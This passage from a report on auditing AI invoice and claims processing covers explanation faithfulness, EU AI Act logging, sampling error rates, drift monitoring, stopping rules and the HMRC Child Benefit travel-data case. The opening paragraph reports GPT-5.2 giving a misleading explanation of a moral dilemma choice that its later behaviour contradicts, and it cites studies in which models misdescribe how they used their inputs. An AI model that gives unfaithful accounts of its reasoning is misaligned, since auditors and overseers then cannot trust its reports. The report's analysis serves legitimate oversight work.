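But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all the predicting models got the second case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men. So even if explanations are informative on average, the one for the payment an auditor is checking may be false.

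*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' statements about how they used each input in financial data with effects calculated by SHAP, the method behind the OCBC reason codes. The models had to choose between a positive, negative or neutral effect, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Their answers matched the calculated effect for 25% to 57% of inputs. This is weak evidence about current models, because the models tested were small and old, and the questions concerned each input in general rather than a particular prediction.

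A record can reasonably include the model's explanation, labelled as model output, but that text should never appear in the field for the clerk's own reason. A clerk who accepts a ready-made sentence has not given a reason, and a later reader would mistake the model's explanation for a separate one written by the clerk.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Three provisions of the AI Act deal with logs. They will apply only to high-risk systems, such as a benefits office's eligibility software.

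| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging that works over the system's lifetime | None stated |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | Six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | Six months |

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the logs to capture events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its launch, and oversee its operation. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification: the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Some guides, such as BAUER GROUP's unfinished compliance document *Record-Keeping*, wrongly present this list as a requirement for every high-risk system.

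Under the rule reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.19*. If a vendor runs the software on its own servers, the benefits office may control very few of the logs, so the contract should specify who keeps which logs and how the office gets access.

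Keeping logs for six months is often not enough. If a company deletes its January logs in July, auditors won't have them when they examine that year's accounts the following spring. A person who challenges a benefit debt may need records that are several years old, as people did under Robodebt.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and versions are not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. This reading goes further than the wording of Article 12, which mentions reviewers only in the biometric list, but it is sound practical advice. The sample record includes whether the clerk saw the software's value first because the review experiments suggest that this affects how far the clerk's approval can be relied on.

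### Keeping less personal data

EU data protection law requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Detailed logs are in tension with this principle. If an insurer stores the page, the prompt, the raw response and the retrieved records for every claim, it may hold four copies of the same diagnosis. The AI Act does not override the principle, since the European Union's 2026 amendment confirms that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act.

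Ojewale and colleagues propose a main log with mostly identifiers, hashes and redacted summaries, which points to fuller records under stricter access rules. Every time someone opens those fuller records, the software logs that as well. The imaginary company could divide its records like this, though tax and accounting laws differ by country and may require longer periods:

| Part of the record | Who can open it | When the company deletes it |
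|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, versions, scores and rule results | Auditors and technical staff | With the invoice |
| Page image, values and reviewer's decision | Clerks on the case and auditors | When the legal period for keeping invoices ends |
| Full prompt and raw response | Named technical staff, with a recorded reason | After the annual audit |
| Review times and screen activity | The review manager | After 12 months, keeping only averages |

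The last row protects the clerks, because review times let a manager watch each of them second by second. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not become an excuse for surveilling workers.

If personal data is stored inside a chain of linked hashes, deleting it breaks the chain. The company can avoid this by storing the data separately and putting only its hash in the chain. The chain then still passes verification after the company deletes the data, but nobody can check the deleted value any more.

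A plain hash of personal data is not safe. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, and a computer can hash all of them almost instantly to find the one that matches. The software should therefore add a long random number to the data before hashing it, store that number with the data, and delete both together.

Most staff can work with only the last four digits of a bank account number, but an auditor investigating a diverted payment needs the whole number. The company should therefore redact records on screen and keep the originals, with tighter access, until their deletion date. It also needs a way to pause deletion for a single case, because a supplier may dispute a payment the week before its records are due to be deleted.

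## Checking performance after launch

A company can also use the records of individual payments to measure how its software performs over time. Software that passed every test before launch can perform worse when a supplier, a fraudster or the vendor changes something.

### A staged launch

New software can take over the work in stages. It starts in shadow mode, reading every invoice without affecting any payment. In the next stage, clerks review every output. After that stage, the software accepts a limited group of fields by itself.

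| Stage | What happens at the imaginary company | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Clerks type the invoices as before and compare their values with the software's | A full month, including month-end, with an acceptable error rate and no unexplained repeated fault |
| Full review | Clerks confirm or correct every value the software proposes | Clerks catch enough planted errors, and fields above the planned threshold meet their error limit |
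| Limited acceptance | The software accepts invoice numbers and dates from 50 familiar suppliers | Random samples of accepted fields stay within the limit for three months |
| Wider acceptance | The company adds one field or group of suppliers at a time | The same evidence for each addition |

The error rate should come from the shadow stage, when clerks type values without seeing the software's. During full review, clerks who catch 75% of errors would find only 2,250 of the 3,000 wrong fields in a month, so the software would seem to have an error rate of 2.25% instead of 3%. Full review is better for testing the screen and the staff. If 833 hours a month is too much for full review, the company can fully review 1,000 invoices in about 83 hours and process the rest the old way.

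A shadow period can uncover faults that tests missed. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an AI agent's output for invented content. On its first day in shadow mode, one rule raised a false alarm because about ten sources had the same star-rating field. In live use, the false alarm would have returned every day. The developers corrected the rule that day and repeated their tests. The monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days, which is fairly good evidence that the fix worked, but a monitor that raises no alarms may also be missing real faults.

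The US Bureau of Labor Statistics gradually expanded its use of software to convert employers' descriptions of workplace injuries into standard codes. The software assigns a code only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. According to the Bureau's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, software assigned 26% of occupation codes in 2014 and about 85% of all six types of code in 2019. In a presentation from that period, the Bureau advises moving slowly, holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the results.

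In 2020 the Bureau of Labor Statistics returned every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders. *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* shows that the share of occupation codes assigned by the software fell from 90% to 65%. After training on these cases, the software assigned about 92% of all codes for 2021 and 2022, but only 81% for 2023, when a new classification system came into use. A company that requires its automated share to keep rising would find it harder to return cases to people in this way.

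### Sampling accepted fields

The imaginary company now accepts 80,000 fields a month, 600 of them wrong. If the number of wrong fields doubled to 1,200 and nothing else changed, reviewers would still see the same 20,000 fields and correct the same 1,800 errors, so every measure of the review queue would look normal. However, a random sample of 3,000 accepted fields would contain about 45 errors instead of 22 or 23.

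Suppose the company checks n random accepted fields and finds no errors. The 95% upper limit is the error rate p at which such a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no errors in 300 fields, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. The same formula gives the roughly 3,000 error-free fields that Lonkar requires for a limit of 0.1%. At thirty seconds per field, checking 300 fields takes two and a half hours and checking 3,000 takes 25 hours.

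A clean sample of 300 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 1% of 80,000 fields is still 800 errors a month. At the company's actual rate of 0.75%, about one sample in ten would contain no errors. The limit also rises quickly once an error appears:

| Errors found in 300 fields | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

These limits apply when each field comes from a different invoice and the checker finds every error. If the checker misses a quarter of the errors, the limit for a clean sample rises from 1% to 1.3%.

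Under the rule, the 26 days without a false alarm are compatible with false alarms on up to 11% of days. *MADP* (2026) reports that a document-processing system handled about 97% of 955 documents without falling back on a non-AI process. The system's 98.5% accuracy was measured on 100 documents in 20 categories, or about five per category. One or two errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate of 5% or 6%, and five documents are far too few to reveal a problem with one supplier.

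### Extra checks on costly or rare items

A simple random sample contains few of the items that matter most. If 8,000 of the 80,000 accepted fields are bank account numbers, a sample of 300 will include only about 30 of them. The company can check more account numbers and weight the results, as it does for unflagged invoices.

| Group | Accepted fields | Checked | Errors found | Fields each check represents | Estimated errors |
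|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account numbers | 8,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Other fields | 72,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 72 | 576 |

The estimated total is 608 errors, or 0.76%. Without weights, 12 errors in 2,000 checks would give a rate of only 0.6%. For a very small group, such as the first invoices from new suppliers, checking every item is easier.

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used such weights in its *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). The VA uses software that extracts data from scanned documents, applies fixed rules and can grant benefits to veterans' survivors without human involvement. The auditors suspected errors were more common when high blood pressure had caused or contributed to the death. They checked 80 of about 1,000 decisions on such deaths and 80 of about 7,500 others.

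Nine of the 160 decisions led to wrong payments. Judging from the published totals, five were in the high blood pressure group, where each checked decision represented about 12, and four were in the other group, where each represented about 89. Weighting the errors accordingly gives an estimate of 418 such decisions out of about 8,100, or 5.1%. The error rates in the two groups, 6.3% and 5.0%, differ by only one case, so the sample does not confirm the suspicion.

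The audit's summary gives the error rate as "at least 2 percent", a lower limit that makes sense for auditors who want to claim only what they can support. Someone deciding whether to keep automatic approval running should look at the upper limit, which was 713 decisions, or almost 9%.

Reviewers also have to check a sample for the right things. Nearly all the decisions or letters lacked required content, such as a full list of the evidence. The department's quality reviews did not reliably find these defects, because the checklist for automated decisions mainly covered whether the software had followed its rules and reached the right result. An analyst had reported the missing evidence in April 2020, but staff closed the report that month without changing anything. Auditors found similar errors in decisions from autumn 2025. In its March 2026 response, the department set a target of 31 October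 for correcting the software.

### Three causes of drift

Drift is a change in documents, transactions or models that makes earlier performance measurements unreliable. The first sign of drift often appears long before anyone knows how many outputs were wrong.

| Cause | Measure that can reveal it | Delay before the company knows the true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier changes its invoice layout | Missing fields, failed rules and unusual values for that supplier | A day if a clerk reads the pages, a month or more if the company waits for a complaint |
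| Fraudsters change their methods | Precision for each kind of flag, and problems found in random unflagged invoices | Often two or three months |
| The software vendor updates its model | Errors on a fixed set of invoices with known answers | Hours for the fixed set, up to a month for live invoices |

Gómez and Sánchez note that older template-based software often failed when a layout changed. A language model may instead return a plausible but wrong value. Suppose a supplier that sends 400 invoices a month moves its order date to where the due date used to be, and the software accepts all 400 wrong dates. If they make up 0.5% of the accepted fields, a random sample of 300 fields would have a 22% chance of missing them all. But if the company tracks the number of days between invoice date and due date for each supplier, it will see the usual 30 days change on the first morning.

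Normal variation should not trigger an alarm. If 2% of a company's 500 daily invoices usually lack a purchase order number, the company expects ten such invoices a day, with a standard deviation of about three. An alarm set at 20 would rarely go off by chance.

Changes in fraud patterns take longest to confirm. If the company pays a forged invoice on 1 December, the real supplier may not ask for its money until January or February. Falling precision can be an early sign of a change, but it cannot show that fraudsters are using a new method that the system does not flag.

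To check model updates, the company can run 200 stored invoices through the software every night and compare the results field by field. The total number of errors alone would not reveal an update that fixes 30 old errors and makes 30 new ones. The company also needs to add recent invoices to the set, or it will gradually stop resembling incoming invoices.

### Monitoring insurance claims

*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026) proposes several of these measures for insurers. The prototype it describes uses a language model to read medical notes, adjusters' reports, telephone transcripts and other claim documents. The model extracts 14 main variables, such as the severity of an injury and the likely cost of the claim. Each known document type has its own set of instructions for the model, called a template. Unfamiliar types go to a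 general fallback template, which gives worse results.

The researchers recommend tracking how often the software uses the fallback template and writing a new template when a new format exceeds 5% of volume. At the imaginary company, that would be 500 invoices a month. Few if any of its 2,000 suppliers send that many, so the software could keep using the fallback template indefinitely for a layout it reads badly. A limit based on the number and cost of errors would work better for payments.

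They also recommend monitoring quality scores separately for each document type. The model's confidence was typically 0.85 to 0.95 for formal letters and settlement documents, but 0.65 to 0.80 for telephone transcripts and claimants' first statements, so a larger share of transcripts would lower average confidence even if the software read each type as well as before.

The last measure is the population rate, the share of claims in which a variable has a value. The prototype allows "unknown" as a value for some variables, so an insurer should count it as missing. A sudden drop in the rate suggests that extraction is failing. A sudden rise is also worth checking because an updated model may have started to produce false values for blank fields.

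Lieberthal and colleagues evaluated the extraction on 20 synthetic claims but did not test this monitoring plan. Two pharmacists gave the extraction average scores of 4.01 and 4.22 out of 5, and their scores differed by at least two points in 38 of 200 assessments. The monitoring measures are sensible and inexpensive, but there is no evidence yet of how quickly they would reveal a real problem.

### Changes that require a new test

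Some drift comes from the company's own changes. A small edit to a prompt can affect every invoice, so the company needs to decide in advance what to retest and who can approve the change.

| Change | Test before use | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| New model or prompt | The fixed set, the calibration and all thresholds, then a period in shadow mode | The accounts payable manager and a technical reviewer |
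| Lower threshold | The accepted error rate on a recent sample | The accounts payable manager and someone from outside the department |
| Higher threshold | Whether reviewers can handle the longer queue | A senior clerk, immediately if necessary |
| Removal of a check | What the check caught over the past three months | The finance director |
| New source or period for supplied data | Number of records, range of dates and share of matches | The owner of the data and the accounts payable manager |

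Tightening a threshold should be easier than loosening it, because tightening only adds review time. The Federal Reserve similarly expects banks to validate a model before first use, but accepts that they may urgently need to use it sooner, if they limit or closely monitor its use.

Systems that learn from corrections need special care. The *MADP* system uses human corrections to update its prompts and extraction rules without retraining the model. If each correction took effect immediately, the system would change slightly every day. The company can instead collect corrections for a week and test them together before applying them.

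*AURA* (2026) describes AI agents that find faults in a recommendation system. Their developers keep every prompt version in a database and can restore an old one without reinstalling the software. Before a model upgrade, they test the prompts against past results. A named person is responsible for every change that goes live.

To undo an update, an invoice company has to restore the model, prompt, calibration and thresholds together, because a threshold chosen for the old scores may be wrong for the new ones. It should practise this before it needs to. If the vendor has withdrawn the old model, the company has to switch to another tested model or to manual work. Restoring the old version does not correct any wrong values the new one has already written.

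### When automatic acceptance stops

The company should write its stopping rules before launch, when nobody is under pressure to clear a backlog.

| What happens | What stops |
|---|---|
| A wrongly accepted account number causes a wrong payment | Automatic acceptance of account numbers for all suppliers |
| One supplier's missing or unusual values exceed the alarm limit | Automatic acceptance for that supplier |
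| The fixed set shows clearly more errors after an update | All automatic acceptance based on the new model |
| A monthly sample of 300 fields contains seven or more errors | Automatic acceptance for the group that the sample covers |
| Nobody has checked a sample for two months, or logging fails | All automatic acceptance |

A company might set 1% as its highest acceptable error rate and stop accepting outputs when a sample of 300 fields contains seven or more errors. If the true error rate were 1%, this rule would stop acceptance only about 3% of the time. That would rise to about 40% of the time at a true rate of 2%, and about 80% at 3%. A company that needs to detect a doubling quickly therefore has to check more fields.

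The company can stop using the software only if enough trained people can take over. Clerks need about 167 hours a month to check the current queue of 20,000 fields, slightly more than the 150 hours one clerk works. Checking all ten fields on 10,000 invoices would take 833 hours, or six clerks. If the software is unusable and clerks have to type every field, at a minute each, they need 1,667 hours, or 11 to 12 clerks. Two clerks working 300 hours between them could check only 3,600 invoices a month, leaving 6,400 unprocessed.

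The company can reduce this number by stopping only the affected fields or suppliers and by processing the invoices with the earliest due dates first. It can also train employees in other departments and have each review some invoices every month. Temporary workers can type totals, but they may not know when a changed account number is suspicious.

### Correcting past outputs

An error in a sample may be one of many. Suppose that on 20 November a clerk finds an invoice where the software entered the net amount of 1,000.00 as the total and left the tax blank. The addition rule did not run, and the software wrongly treated this as a pass.

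1. The company stops accepting totals when the addition rule has not run.
2. It searches its records for every accepted invoice with the same rule result, from all suppliers and back to the last version of the software that handled the case correctly. The search finds 175 invoices.
3. Clerks read the 175 pages. On 160, the total is wrong, and the company has already paid 90 of those. If each payment was 250.00 too low, it owes 22,500.00.
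4. The company corrects the totals and anything calculated from them, then pays the difference.
5. It tells the affected suppliers what happened and withdraws any late fees or complaints that resulted from the error.
6. It changes the rule permanently and adds several of the invoices to the fixed test set.

The search should start before the date of the first complaint, because earlier errors may have gone unnoticed. It can still miss related errors that left a different trace in the records. If the company checks 300 accepted invoices outside the list and finds none wrong, up to 1% of the others could still be affected.

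### Child Benefit payments in the United Kingdom

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, so HMRC began using travel records to flag people who might have moved abroad. It matched databases rather than using a machine-learning model, but a company could mishandle an AI system's flags in the same way. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) covers the project from pilot to relaunch.

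Travel records cannot prove where someone lives, partly because they can include people who cancelled a trip. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll records for evidence of a current UK job before opening an enquiry. This removed 12% of the matches. Of the 3,656 enquiries HMRC opened, 61% concerned people who were not eligible.

HMRC expanded the project in August 2025. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, so it used temporary workers. HMRC considered the payroll check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. Staff made this decision in a workshop, without a formal risk assessment or a single senior person responsible for the project.

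The travel data also changed. The pilot covered absences in the previous 12 months, but the expanded project covered five years. HMRC did not notice at first because the share of claimants with a match had stayed about the same. Checking the dates of the absences would have revealed the change.

The people affected revealed the problem in October, when calls to HMRC increased and newspapers reported that families had lost payments they were entitled to. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and returned through Ireland by land, so the data showed no return journey. HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries by then. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports that more than 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning.

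HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October and reviewed the existing ones. It ran a simpler payroll check on people whose payments it had suspended and automatically restored some payments. It also apologised, let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, gave them four more weeks to respond, and offered compensation for financial loss or distress. It had completed about 76% of enquiries into claims that proved valid by mid-November and 93% by the end of December.

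HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long it took on average to restore a payment. By April 2026, it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. The harm may have been greater than this sum suggests, because claimants had to show their losses. The expanded project still saved an estimated £60 million, so the travel data was useful despite the way HMRC had used it.

When HMRC resumed enquiries in March 2026, it again ran the payroll check before opening an enquiry and gave people a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payments. It also excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland. It opened no more than 50 new cases a week at first, with extra quality checks and follow-up calls, and raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April. At 100 a week, it would take about four and a half years to open as many enquiries as it had opened between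 August and October 2025.
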